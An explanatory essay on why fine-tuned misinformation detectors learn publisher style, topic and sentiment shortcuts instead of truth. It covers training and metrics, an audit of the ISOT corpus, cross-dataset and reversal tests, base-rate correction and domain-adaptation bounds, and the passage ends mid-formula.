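# Why misinformation detectors trained on one domain are hard to interpret and hard to reuse

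## How a misinformation detector is trained and tested

A misinformation detector is a program that estimates whether a piece of text, such as a news article, a social media post or a single claim, is false. Misinformation means false information, whether or not its author meant to deceive. Work on such programs picked up after the 2016 US presidential election, according to *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (2024) by Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues. The programs were appealing partly because people post false claims faster than human fact-checkers can investigate them.

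Many of these programs are fine-tuned detectors. The developer starts with a language model that others have trained on a large body of ordinary text and trains it further on a smaller collection of texts with labels such as "real" and "fake".

### From a sentence to a label

A neural network works only on numbers, so a tokenizer first cuts a sentence such as "Garlic cures the flu." into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and replaces each one with an integer from a fixed list. For BERT, a language model that underlies many detectors, the list has 30,000 entries, according to the paper that introduced it, *BERT* (2018). The tokenizer also adds one marker at the start of the text and another at the end. In *Behind the pipeline*, a chapter of Hugging Face's online course, "I hate this so much!" becomes eight integers, one for each of the five words, one for the exclamation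 mark and two for the markers.

The integers then go into the encoder, a stack of layers (twelve in the smaller version of BERT). The encoder turns each integer into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and every layer recalculates each vector using the vectors of all the other tokens. "Cures" therefore gets a different vector in a sentence about flu than in one about ham. The encoder learned to do this in pretraining, for which BERT's developers used 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia, none of it labeled as true or false. They picked 15% of the tokens at random, hid most of those, and adjusted the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it could predict the missing words from their surroundings.

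What remains is a small classification layer. It uses only the final vector of the opening marker, which serves as a summary of the whole text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the step as a formula, p(y | x) = softmax(Wh + b), where h is that vector, W a table of weights and b a constant for each label. The part in brackets produces one raw score per label. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and add up to 1. Suppose the scores for the garlic sentence are 2 for "fake" and 0 for "real":

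- fake: e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88
- real: e⁰ / (e² + e⁰) = 1 / 8.39 = 0.12

The detector returns "fake" with a score of 0.88. That score depends only on the gap between the raw scores, so raw scores of 12 and 10 would have given the same result. In the Hugging Face example, which classifies sentences by sentiment, a gap of about 7.5 gives a score of 0.9995.

The program calculates the 0.88 from the wording and the model's weights, without using any source about garlic or flu, so the figure is not the chance that garlic fails to cure the flu. The network outputs only a position, 0 or 1, and a table in the model's settings matches that position to the word "fake".

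### What fine-tuning changes

Before fine-tuning, the classification layer is untrained and its scores are meaningless. The developer feeds in a labelled text and computes a loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. For the garlic sentence, an output of 0.88 gives a loss of 0.13 if the label is "fake" and 2.13 if it is "real". An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss and moves on to the next batch of texts.

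With two labels, the new layer adds 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights to BERT's 110 million, and fine-tuning adjusts all of them together. This takes little computation because the model starts from pretrained weights. Any of the fine-tuning results in the BERT paper can be reproduced within a few hours on a single graphics processor.

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) used a typical setup, training DistilBERT on 27,177 news articles. DistilBERT is a smaller relative of BERT with 66 million weights. Verma made two passes through the articles in batches of sixteen and cut each article off after 256 tokens. The average article had 415 words, so the model never received the end of a typical one. Verma repeated one of the tests with twice the limit to check that the cutoff did not determine the outcome.

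The loss measures only how well the detector's predictions match the labels. Any pattern in the texts that helps predict the labels will lower it, whether or not the pattern is related to truth.

### Splitting the data and counting the errors

A model can memorise its training texts, so developers hold some texts back from training to evaluate it. Verma randomly assigned 70% of 38,826 articles to training, 10% to validation (comparing versions of a model and choosing one) and 20% to the final test. *A Large Language Model LLM Approach to COVID-19 Fake News Detection* (2026) uses the same proportions. *Toward Verifiable Misinformation Detection* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 20% for validation and 10% for the test.

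This is an in-domain test, because the test texts come from the same dataset as the training texts. A cross-dataset test uses texts from a dataset that was not used for training. Verma states formally that the error rate on held-out texts matches the error rate in use only if the texts in use follow roughly the same distribution as the dataset.

Verma's in-domain test of a simpler, linear classifier gives real counts to work with. There were 7,766 test articles:

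| | Classifier output: fake | Classifier output: real |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled fake | 3,536 | 44 |
| Labelled real | 24 | 4,162 |

Researchers draw four common measures from such a table.

- Accuracy is the share of all articles that received the right label: 7,698 / 7,766 = 0.991.
- Precision is the share of articles flagged as fake that carry the label "fake": 3,536 / 3,560 = 0.993.
- Recall is the share of fake articles that the classifier flagged: 3,536 / 3,580 = 0.988.
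- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R), 2PR / (P + R) = 0.990. It lies closer to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot make up for poor recall with excellent precision.

If a platform acts on the output, the 24 false alarms suppress legitimate articles and the 44 misses let fake ones through, but accuracy counts both errors equally. *Linked Credibility Reviews for Explainable Misinformation Detection* (Denaux and Gomez-Perez, 2020) lists results for two detectors that use only an article's content and have nearly equal accuracy, 0.63 and 0.65. The first has a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.46, so its flags are usually right, but it misses more than half of the fake articles. The second has a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.79, so it finds most of the fake articles but raises many false alarms. A developer can also trade one error for the other within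 a single model by raising or lowering the score at which it flags a text.

Accuracy is least useful as a measure when one class is rare. Google's developer guidance gives the example of a class that makes up 1% of the data, where a model that never flags anything is 99% accurate. Nearly half of Verma's test articles were fake, which is far from the mix that a reader meets online. If only 1 article in 100 were fake and the error rates in Verma's table stayed the same, then out of 10,000 articles the classifier would flag 99 of the 100 fake ones and 57 of the 9,900 real ones. Precision would drop from 0.993 to less than two thirds, while accuracy would rise slightly to 0.994.

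Scores also depend on how many grades of truthfulness the labels distinguish. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on several datasets and measured an accuracy of 81% on FakeNewsNet, a collection of real and fake news, 78% on claims about COVID-19, and 52% on LIAR, a collection of short political statements with six grades of truthfulness. These accuracies are not directly comparable, because random guessing would be right 17% of the time with six equally common grades and 50% of the time with two labels.

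### Classifying wording, checking claims, rating sources

People use "misinformation detection" for at least three tasks, and the garlic sentence shows how far apart they are.

A fine-tuned detector classifies text by its wording. Xiao and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 248 detection papers, call such cues proxies, meaning that they may correlate with falsehood but do not establish whether a statement is true.

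Evidence-based verification uses information from outside the text. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) divides it into extracting the claim, retrieving evidence, and producing a justification with a verdict. For the garlic sentence, that would mean finding medical studies and judging whether they support it. In *Contradiction to Consensus* (2026), the possible verdicts are "supported", "refuted" and "not enough evidence". A detector with only the labels "real" and "fake" has no equivalent of "not enough evidence", and its two probabilities must add up to 1 even for a claim that nobody has yet been able to check.

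Source rating assesses the publisher rather than the individual sentence. Several services rate news sites, and their ratings do not fully agree. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.81 between the ratings of Media Bias/Fact Check and NewsGuard. A publisher's rating does not establish whether a particular sentence is true, because a careful newspaper can print an error and a disreputable site can publish accurate information.

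One system can do these tasks with separate tools. Cui and colleagues built an agent, a language model that can call other programs, and gave it two tools. One searches the web for evidence, and the other looks up each source's reliability in a list of 2,847 sources.

A distinction between veracity and credibility underlies the three tasks. Veracity is whether a claim is true. Credibility is an estimate, based on the available signals, of how much a text or source deserves belief. Srba and colleagues point out that content can lack credibility without being false. Denaux and Gomez-Perez chose to estimate credibility because they thought the AI systems of 2020 could not truly assess veracity, which requires finding new information and relating it to the world. Agents that search the web now do some of that work, but their verdicts still depend on the evidence they find.

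### What "domain" means

A domain is the setting that a dataset comes from. It has several components, and two datasets can match in one but differ in the rest. In work on source ratings, "domain" can also mean a web address.

Topic is the most familiar component of a domain. *Cross-Domain Fake News Detection on Unseen Domains* (2026) treats politics, entertainment and COVID-19 as separate domains. Domains can also differ by publisher. All the real articles in Verma's corpus came from a single newswire, Reuters. Text type, another component, covers form and length. Verma's articles average 415 words, while the statements in the LIAR test set average about 18. Period and language are also components. *MANTIS* (2026), a stress test for detectors, reserves the newest 20% of cases under each label for testing and uses one Chinese dataset alongside two English ones.

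Differences in labelling rules are easier to overlook. Xiao and Mayer note that the fact-checking site PolitiFact uses six grades, from "pants-on-fire" to "true", while GossipCop, a source of labels for entertainment news, used a scale from 0 to 10. Converting one scheme into another requires choosing a cutoff between true and false. To reduce PolitiFact's grades to two, Verma counted "half-true" as real and "barely-true" as fake, and conceded that the boundary was debatable. The same sentence could therefore be labelled "real" in one dataset and "fake" in another.

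Language technology has no agreed definition of "domain". Plank (2016), in *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP*, proposed thinking of a domain as a region in a space with many dimensions, including topic, genre, language and the writer's age. An experiment in the same paper shows why one dimension is not enough. Plank trained a program to mark words as nouns, verbs and so on, using text from the *Wall Street Journal*. It was right 98% of the time on other text from the newspaper, 92% on one sample of tweets and 67% on another. The medium alone would therefore have been a poor guide to the program's accuracy, since both samples came from Twitter.

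### Three limits, as stated in 2020

Denaux and Gomez-Perez wrote that most detectors of the time relied on deep learning models fine-tuned to specific domains. They said these models were difficult to interpret and their results were not machine readable.

Each limit comes from the steps above. Fine-tuning fits the weights to one labelled collection, and an in-domain test does not show how the detector performs in other domains. The model computes the label using millions of weights, none of which corresponds to a reason that a person could check. The output "fake, 0.88" is hard for another program to use because it does not specify whether "fake" means invented, misleading or published by a site with a bad reputation. Denaux and Gomez-Perez acknowledged that many tools let other software connect to them, but each used its own format.

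They concluded that only "a select expert audience in very specific settings" could use such systems, presumably because an expert can find out which data a detector was trained on, check its verdict against evidence, and write the code that translates its output. Someone who sees the verdict next to a post on a phone can rarely do any of that.

This judgement was about the systems of 2020, and the paper proposed a remedy, a network of programs that exchange credibility reviews in a shared format. It based the diagnosis on a review of existing tools, not on an experiment measuring the three limits in other people's detectors. Four years later, Srba and colleagues still listed weak performance on unfamiliar data and poor explainability among the recognised faults of fake news detection, though machine readability was not on their list. Researchers also kept fine-tuning models of the same family,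 as the COVID-19 detectors of 2026 show. The agent that Cui and colleagues built instead searches for evidence and writes a report on it, so it does not necessarily share the older detectors' faults.

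## What the labels teach: publisher, topic and style instead of truth

A fine-tuned detector learns whatever in its training texts predicts the labels, so what it learns depends on how people collected those texts. Checking news articles one at a time takes skilled work. It is much easier to download thousands of articles from reputable publishers as true examples and thousands from disreputable publishers as false ones. The two classes then differ in who wrote and edited them as well as in truthfulness, and a language model learns the difference in writing much more easily.

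### How a shortcut forms

Suppose the "real" articles come from a newswire and the "fake" ones from partisan websites. The newswire's editors open each report with a city and the agency's name, attribute statements with "said", and give the day of the week. The websites embed videos and credit photo libraries.

During fine-tuning, linking the word "said" to the label "real" lowers the loss on a great many articles. The fact that garlic does not cure the flu would help with perhaps one article, and only if the model already encoded it. After a few thousand updates, the detector classifies nearly every training article correctly by house style. The loss is then close to zero, so further training barely changes the weights and the detector learns little else.

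When a detector learns to recognize publisher, topic or style instead of truth, researchers call it shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in a dataset but does not make a text true or false.

Verma states the problem in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Each article is a pair (s, c), where s is the publisher's signature (style, formatting and editorial habits) and c is the content that bears on truth. With y for the label, the claim is:

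I(s; y) in the dataset ≫ I(s; y) in use

If the two labels are equally common, I(s; y) ranges from 0 bits, when the signature is independent of the label, to 1 bit, when it determines the label. In Verma's corpus, the true and false articles come from separate sets of publishers. Anyone who recognised the publisher would know the label, so I(s; y) is close to 1 bit.

The publisher can reveal much less about an article's label when a dataset mixes true and false articles from the same publishers. *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News* (Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues, 2017) used 1,627 articles that BuzzFeed journalists had checked one by one, from three mainstream, three far-left and three far-right publishers. Among the 1,563 articles with factual content, the uncertainty about whether an article was mostly true is 0.70 bits. Knowing which of the three groups the publisher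 belongs to reduces that uncertainty by only 0.21 bits.

No publisher in Verma's corpus has both true and false articles, so a rule based on facts and a rule based on house style would score the same. Neither more articles of the same kind nor a larger model would distinguish the two rules.

Detectors can also use topic as a shortcut. *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues, 2021) examined FakeNewsNet, whose labels come from fact-checking sites. A simple word-counting classifier given only the headlines learned to treat "brad", "pitt" and "jenner" as signs of unreliable news, and reached about 78% accuracy. BERT, given the articles as well, reached 81%. The researchers attributed this to the stories that fact-checking sites select, since most of the unreliable articles had clickbait headlines about celebrities.

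In several large datasets, every article is labelled with its publisher's rating, so a detector that predicted the labels perfectly would have learned to rate publishers. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an accurate *Daily Mail* report about a lawsuit. It counts as unreliable because the newspaper has a low rating, although outlets with high ratings ran much the same story that day.

### An audit of the ISOT corpus

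Verma uses the ISOT "Fake and Real News" dataset, one of the most widely used misinformation datasets. It pairs 21,417 Reuters articles with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checking organisations had flagged. Studies that use it routinely report accuracy above 0.98, and Verma wanted to find out what such scores measure.

The main probe was logistic regression, a linear classifier that gives each word or pair of words one weight and adds up the weights. It uses no facts about the world and almost no information about word order, so if it does well, the task does not need much reasoning.

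Verma found three leaks that let a classifier predict the label without judging whether an article is true. The first is the "subject" field. Its value is always "politicsNews" or "worldnews" for real articles and one of six other values for fake ones, so the field alone gives away the label. The second is the agency's name, which appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. The third is duplication. With a simple random split, 19% of the test articles also appear word for word in the training set.

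| What the logistic regression received | F1 |
|---|---|
| Subject field only, no article text | 1.000 |
| Title and body, nothing removed | 0.9935 |
| Title and body, without duplicates and the agency's name | 0.9814 |
| The same, with 543 training articles instead of 27,177 | 0.9334 |
| The same, titles only | 0.9265 |
| The same, without the 1,000 most heavily weighted words | 0.9263 |

The classifier scored 0.9935 without the subject field, and closing the other two leaks lowered its score by only 1.21 points. These leaks therefore explain little of the high score. The rest comes from a general difference in how the two groups of publishers write. The strongest signs of a real article were "said", weekdays and other newswire conventions, while the strongest signs of a fake one included "video", "featured image" and "getty images". Deleting the top thousand words still left an F1 score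 above 0.92, so a developer cannot clean the corpus by filtering out suspicious terms.

The paper's results are easy to check, which matters because Verma is an independent researcher and the only author. Verma released the code, random seeds and derived numbers, and the corpus is public. The experiments with linear classifiers take about twelve minutes on one processor.

### New topics and new datasets

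Newswire style might still be useful if the same cues worked on other material. Verma first tested this within ISOT, training on US political news from Reuters and three categories of fake articles, then testing on world news from Reuters and the remaining three fake categories.

The results use average precision, a ranking measure that equals 1 if every fake article scores higher than every real one and does not depend on where the developer sets the cutoff. The best linear classifier fell from 0.9995 on the ordinary random split to 0.9475 on the new subjects, while DistilBERT fell from 1.0000 to 0.8711. When Verma repeated the DistilBERT test with five random seeds, the average was 0.861, and even the best run scored below the linear classifier.

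At its normal cutoff, DistilBERT was close to useless. It flagged roughly 8,800 of the 11,024 test articles, of which only about 1,300 were fake. The smaller share of fake articles in the test set caused part of this failure, but after an adjustment for the new base rate, DistilBERT's F1 score was still only 0.689, compared with 0.943 for the linear classifier. The developer would have had no warning, because DistilBERT's F1 score was 0.9995 on the validation articles, which came from the same subjects as the training articles.

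The larger model had apparently fitted the publishers' style more closely, so its performance fell further when that style changed. This evidence comes from one small transformer trained with one standard recipe, and Verma does not claim that every larger model would do worse. The split also changes several things at once, because the subject labels partly reflect which site an article came from. Splitting by date hardly reduced performance, presumably because the publishers' habits were stable over the roughly two years that the corpus mostly covers.

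Verma then trained the models on all of ISOT and tested them on LIAR, the collection of short political statements. The three models had ROC-AUC scores between 0.54 and 0.57. ROC-AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen fake text a higher score than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5. All three models were also less accurate than a program that labels every statement "real".

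However, a model trained on full articles might fail on LIAR's statements simply because they are so short. Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) largely remove that doubt in *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias* by training BERT on ISOT and testing it on two other collections of whole articles. Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.999 on ISOT, 0.354 on a dataset from the competition site Kaggle and 0.224 on FakeNewsNet. Its accuracy on the Kaggle articles was 0.548, and both Kaggle scores match those of a program that gives every article the same label. On FakeNewsNet, where about a quarter of the articles are fake, its accuracy was 0.285, close to the result of calling everything fake.

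### Changing the facts and keeping the style

A more direct test is to keep an article's style and make its content false, which Xiao and Mayer did as part of their survey. The survey also gives some idea of how rarely developers run such checks. About 70% of the papers that reported performance had accuracy above 80% on at least one task. Every method for classifying whole articles relied on proxies such as sentiment, genre or word frequency. In 42% of the papers on articles, the researchers trained and tested on the same news topic. Across the whole survey, fewer than 10% of the methods were tested on data from the time of the study, and fewer than 5% were tested in a live setting.

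Xiao and Mayer also tried to repeat published results, but they obtained both code and data in fewer than 30% of their attempts. One study they could repeat, from 2021, used a neural network to classify news articles. The network's accuracy was 0.995 on ISOT and 0.987 on a scrubbed version of the corpus. Xiao and Mayer then collected 100 true articles from Reuters and 100 from the *New York Times*. In half of each set, they changed names and statistics and negated verbs but kept the tone and house style. The network's accuracy was 0.507 on the Reuters set and 0.492 on the *New York Times* set.

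A detector that cannot distinguish altered articles from unaltered ones should have an accuracy near 0.5. If it labels a share *a* of the unaltered articles "real", it will label about the same share of the altered ones "real". It then correctly classifies *a* of the unaltered half and 1 − *a* of the altered half, so its accuracy is (a + 1 − a) / 2 = 0.5, whatever the value of *a*.

The samples are small, and with 100 articles the accuracy could easily be off by ten points. The paper's breakdown by type of error is also hard to accept, because it shows the network rejecting every unaltered Reuters article in the mixed set, although the network had accepted about 73 of the 100 originals from which that set came. The overall accuracy is safer to rely on, and it is consistent with an earlier experiment.

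In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) found that stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, could reveal what had written a text but very little about whether the text was true. They trained Grover, a strong detector of the time, to tell original *New York Times* articles from copies in which they had reversed a few statements. Its accuracy was 53% with two reversals per article and only 65% with ten. The same kind of detector was excellent at recognising authorship, with an F1 score of 0.94 for detecting when a language model had added a single sentence to a human-written article.

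Schuster and colleagues also asked two volunteers to judge whether statements that a language model had added to news stories were true. The volunteer who worked from the text alone had an F1 score of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The volunteer who could look things up scored 0.84. Two people are too few for a general estimate, but the comparison fits the idea that the detector and the first volunteer did worse because they lacked outside information.

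Proxies are just as common in work that classifies accounts or whole websites. Xiao and Mayer repeated a study that identified troll accounts on Reddit from six counts of their interactions with known trolls. Only one count, the number of comments on posts where trolls had also commented, consistently gave an accuracy above 0.6, and ordinary users comment on such posts too. Researchers in another study had rated news websites by combining text with web traffic, social media and domain data. Text alone did about as well as the full combination in 11 of 12 tests, so the classifier relied mostly on text.

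### Reversing the shortcut

Experiments on new data show that accuracy falls, but not how much of the fall is due to a particular shortcut. *Truth over Tricks* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) isolated individual shortcuts across seven detectors and 16 datasets.

If sentiment is the shortcut, false texts in the training and validation sets are negative in tone and real ones are positive. The researchers then reverse this link in the test set. A detector that has learned only sentiment will have an accuracy of 0%, while one that ignores sentiment will keep its usual accuracy. Scores in these tests can therefore fall far below the 50% expected from guessing. A score of 10% means that the detector is very consistently following a rule that now gives the wrong answer.

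Wan and colleagues linked traits of the texts to the labels in two ways. They sorted existing texts by sentiment, style, topic or perplexity, a measure of how predictable the wording is to a language model. They also had a language model rewrite texts so that a trait such as tone or word choice varied with the label while the content stayed the same. Human annotators who checked the rewritten texts still judged authenticity with 91.2% accuracy.

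With existing texts, the effect depended heavily on the dataset. The detector was based on DeBERTa, a newer relative of BERT. On Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, the sentiment test reduced its accuracy from 89.7% to 31.0%. On two Kaggle datasets, the same test made little or no difference, and in a few cases accuracy rose. Some of the test sets were probably tiny. On one of them, accuracies of 88.2% and 41.2% match 15 and 7 correct answers out of 17. The individual figures are therefore less reliable than the general pattern.

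The rewritten texts gave a clearer result because the researchers could average over all 16 datasets. BERT's accuracy fell from its usual 78.1% to 17.3% after general rewriting, 9.1% with sentiment as the shortcut, 8.8% with tone and 7.0% with word choice. DeBERTa fell from 80.2% to 6.4% in the word-choice test. If a detector is misled by the shortcut on a share *q* of the texts and otherwise performs as usual, its accuracy will be (1 − q) times the usual figure. On that rough model, word choice misled DeBERTa on 92% of the texts. Three detectors designed to resist such biases also had low accuracies, between 7% and 23%.

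There is also direct evidence that the detectors learned the shortcut. After training with sentiment as the shortcut, DeBERTa improved by up to 26.7% on two unrelated sentiment-classification tasks, although nobody had trained it to classify sentiment.

Two features of the experiment's design limit how far its results apply to ordinary detectors. First, the shortcut predicts the label perfectly in training, which makes this a worst case. Real datasets can have such a perfect link, as ISOT's subject field does, but most shortcuts are weaker. Second, the BERT and DeBERTa detectors use frozen embeddings, meaning that their pretrained weights stay fixed and training adjusts only a small network that receives the resulting vectors. A fully fine-tuned detector can also change its internal vectors, which gives it more freedom to use both the content and the shortcut. Verma's DistilBERT was fully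 fine-tuned and still relied on the shortcut, so we can't assume that fine-tuning solves the problem, but the percentages do not carry over directly.

Two of the seven detectors were language models that answered from a prompt, without training on the datasets. Their accuracy hardly changed in the reversal tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that such models capture deeper meaning. A simpler explanation is that, without that training, they had not learned the link that the tests reversed. They also had little accuracy to lose, since they started at 53.9% and 58.8%.

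#### Rewriting texts to remove the shortcut

*Truth over Tricks* uses a language model to rewrite every text, both before training and before classification, to remove the misleading trait. The rewrite is a paraphrase, a summary limited to the facts, or a version that makes the trait neutral, for example by neutralizing the sentiment. The table shows BERT's average accuracy in the reversal tests, in percent.

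| Shortcut | No remedy | Paraphrase | Factual summary | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General rewriting | 17.3 | 38.8 | 44.1 | 29.9 |
| Sentiment | 9.1 | 14.7 | 40.0 | 34.9 |
| Tone | 8.8 | 58.6 | 55.9 | 57.1 |
| Word choice | 7.0 | 63.4 | 45.2 | 49.1 |
| Simulated age of the author | 73.4 | 71.1 | 71.7 | 71.8 |

The paper reports these gains as relative improvements of up to 838%. The largest was for a bias-resistant detector whose accuracy in the word-choice test rose from 6.8% to 63.9%, still 14.5 points below its ordinary accuracy of 78.4%. For BERT with sentiment as the shortcut, the best version reached 40.0%, which is still worse than guessing. Combining versions can help. On a dataset of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, DeBERTa's accuracy with sentiment as the shortcut was 44.8% with neutral versions alone and 69.2% with neutral versions and summaries.

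In the last row of the table, rewriting the texts lowered accuracy by about two points. The language model was poor at imitating authors of different ages, so there was hardly any shortcut for the rewriting to remove.

Removing a shortcut also does not give a detector the knowledge it lacks. Wan and colleagues built two datasets of short factual statements, some with a wrong answer in place of the right one. Existing detectors did only slightly better than guessing on these statements, even in ordinary tests without any reversal.

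### When style is a fair signal

Detectors that rely on style can reasonably be defended, because some publishers print far more falsehoods than others and tend to write differently. A reader who distrusts a page full of capital letters and outrage is using style as evidence, and will often be right. On this view, a detector that does the same has learned a real sign of falsehood.

Of the 299 articles that BuzzFeed's journalists rated at least partly false, 97% came from hyperpartisan publishers. Potthast and colleagues used style to separate hyperpartisan from mainstream news fairly well (F1 score of 0.78), and satire from both (0.81). But when they used style to separate fake from real articles, the F1 score was only 0.46.

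The gap makes sense because those publishers also printed many mostly true articles. A perfect detector of hyperpartisan style would flag 749 of the articles with factual content, including 291 of the 299 fake ones. The other 458 (61%) would be mostly true. That might be acceptable if flagged articles go to a human fact-checker, and Potthast and colleagues recommend using style for such pre-screening. But a flag would be a poor basis for telling readers that an article is false.

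Some of what a detector learns also applies to new publishers. Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa, another relative of BERT, on a dataset in which articles inherit their publisher's rating. Its accuracy was 96.9% with a random split, but averaged 80.4% when the test articles came only from publishers absent from training. Guessing would give 50%. These results suggest that the model had partly memorised publishers' labels but had also learned something that unreliable publishers share. Accuracy on the new publishers varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 12 points. Because the labels were ratings of publishers, the 80.4% measures how well the model recognises a type of publisher, not how well it recognises false articles.

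Training on a wide range of publishers seems to help. Kishi and colleagues trained BERT on NELA-GT-2019, which contains articles from 261 news sources, again using publishers' ratings as labels. Its F1 score was 0.671 on the Kaggle dataset and 0.600 on FakeNewsNet, both much higher than the ISOT-trained model's scores. With so many publishers in each class, no single house style predicts the label, so the model has to rely on patterns shared across publishers. But those patterns were less predictive a year later, and the model's score fell from 0.787 on other articles in the 2019 collection to 0.613 on the 2020 edition, which used the same labelling policy.

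Style is therefore useful for tasks that aim to identify a style or the kind of publisher behind it, such as recognising satire, finding hyperpartisan sites, or choosing which articles a fact-checker should read first. It misleads when an article's style does not reflect its accuracy, as when someone changes one number in a genuine article. Language models make this more common, because honest and dishonest writers can use the same model and produce much the same prose.

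Writers can also change their style on purpose. Only one of the article-level papers in Xiao and Mayer's survey tested its detector against such changes, and the detector's accuracy dropped from above 80% to about 50%.

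## What changes between settings, and how each change causes errors

A joint probability distribution, P(X, Y), describes how often each combination of text (X) and label (Y) occurs in a labelled dataset. Distribution shift is any difference between that distribution and the distribution of the data a detector is used on. *Shift Happens* (2021), a paper on adjusting classifiers, names three main kinds of shift and puts all others in a fourth category.

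- The texts change (covariate shift). P(X) is different, but a given text would still get the same label. For example, a detector trained on election news has to classify claims about vaccines.
- The share of false texts changes (prior probability shift). P(Y) is different, but the false texts look like the false texts in training, and the true ones like the true ones. For example, half the training texts are false but only 2% of the posts on a platform are.
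- The rule linking text to label changes (concept shift). P(Y | X) is different, so the same text gets a different label. One dataset might count "half-true" claims as real and another might count them as fake. Events can also change the rule: "The minister has resigned" may be false on Monday and true on Friday.

Training fits a detector's weights only to the texts in its training set and doesn't correct the errors it would make on other texts. A change in the texts can therefore cause errors that wouldn't occur if the detector had learned the right rule for every possible text.

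The kind of shift also depends on which features a detector uses. If someone changes one number in a genuine Reuters article, the rule linking the whole text to its truth stays the same. But for a detector that relies on house style, the rule changes, because a style that always went with "real" now sometimes goes with "fake".

### When false texts are rarer than in training

A change in the share of false texts causes errors even if the texts look exactly as they did in training. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity (recall) of 95% and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it leaves 95% of true items alone. It runs on 10,000 items, of which 2% are false.

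- Of the 200 false items, it flags 190 and misses 10.
- Of the 9,800 true items, it flags 490 and leaves 9,310 alone.

If 2% of 10,000 items are false, a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 680 items. Only 190 of those are false, so its precision is 28%. On a test set that was half false, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. With 2% of items false and the same sensitivity, it would need a specificity of about 98.1% for half of its flags to be right, and 99.8% for 90% of them to be right.

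The scores need correcting too. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give a formula that follows from Bayes' theorem. If p is the detector's score for "fake", π the share of fakes in training and π′ the share in use, the corrected score is

p′ = (π′/π)p / [(π′/π)p + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π))(1 − p)]

For a score of 0.90 from a detector trained on equal shares and used where 2% of texts are false, this gives

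p′ = (0.04 × 0.90) / (0.04 × 0.90 + 1.96 × 0.10) = 0.036 / 0.232 = 0.16

So an article that the detector scores as 90% likely to be false is probably true. The original score would have to exceed 98% for the article to be more likely false than true.

The correction assumes that the texts within each class are the same as in training, which is rarely true for misinformation. It also assumes that the scores are reasonable estimates of probability, which an accuracy test doesn't check. Finally, it requires the new share of each class, which Saerens and colleagues estimate by correcting all the scores with a first guess, taking the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeating until the estimate stops changing. They tested this on artificial data, with a network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up only 10% of the test data, the method estimated its share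 at 14.7% on average, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% using the true share.

Small errors in the estimated share of false texts matter more when false texts are rare. If the true share were 2% and the estimate were 5%, the corrected score in the example would be 0.32 instead of 0.16.

The share of fake articles and the texts themselves usually change together. When Verma tested a linear classifier on new subjects within the ISOT corpus, the share of fakes in the test set fell from 46% to 12%, and the F1 score fell from 0.990 to 0.807. With the original share restored, the score was 0.943, so the change in share caused most of the loss, and the change in articles caused about five points of it.

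### A ceiling on the error in a new domain

How badly can a detector do when the texts and the rule change? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit. They call the training domain the source (S) and the new domain the target (T). For any classifier h from a given family, such as all linear classifiers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d(S, T) + λ

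The first term, ε_S(h), is the classifier's error rate in the training domain, which an in-domain test estimates.

The second term, ½d, measures how far apart the two sets of texts are for this family of classifiers. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in the family, between how often a pair disagrees in one domain and how often it disagrees in the other. For example, a classifier that follows house style and one that follows the facts would never disagree in a corpus like ISOT. They would disagree half the time in a collection where half the articles have the "wrong" style for their content, so ½d between the two would be at least 0.5.

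Disagreement between classifiers doesn't depend on the true labels, so a developer can estimate the divergence from unlabelled texts. The developer trains a classifier to tell which domain a text came from, and the better it does, the larger the divergence. The estimate depends on the family of classifiers used. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) illustrates this with two mixed sets of points that a nonlinear classifier can separate fairly well but a linear one can't.

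The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can achieve across both domains:

λ = min over h of [ε_S(h) + ε_T(h)]

The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h*. In the new domain, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree there at most ½d more often than in the training domain, where they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. Adding these terms gives the bound.

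Different label definitions raise λ because no classifier can match both. Suppose two datasets contain the same mix of political claims, 20% of them half-true, and one dataset labels the half-true claims "real" while the other labels them "fake". The divergence is zero because the texts are the same. But any classifier that gives each text one label will be wrong about every half-true claim in one dataset or the other, so λ is at least 0.20. More training data or a larger model won't reduce it. A developer who checked only the divergence would miss the problem. Estimating λ requires labels from both domains.

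The bound is an upper limit on error, so a high value doesn't mean that a detector will fail. If the three terms are 0.02, 0.40 and 0.10, the error in the new domain could be as high as 0.52 or as low as 0.08. The lower limit is 0.08 because the classifier's errors in the original and new domains must add up to at least λ, which is 0.10 here.

It is also hard to calculate a useful value for a language model. The full theorem adds a margin for estimating the divergence from a limited sample of m texts per domain:

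4√[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

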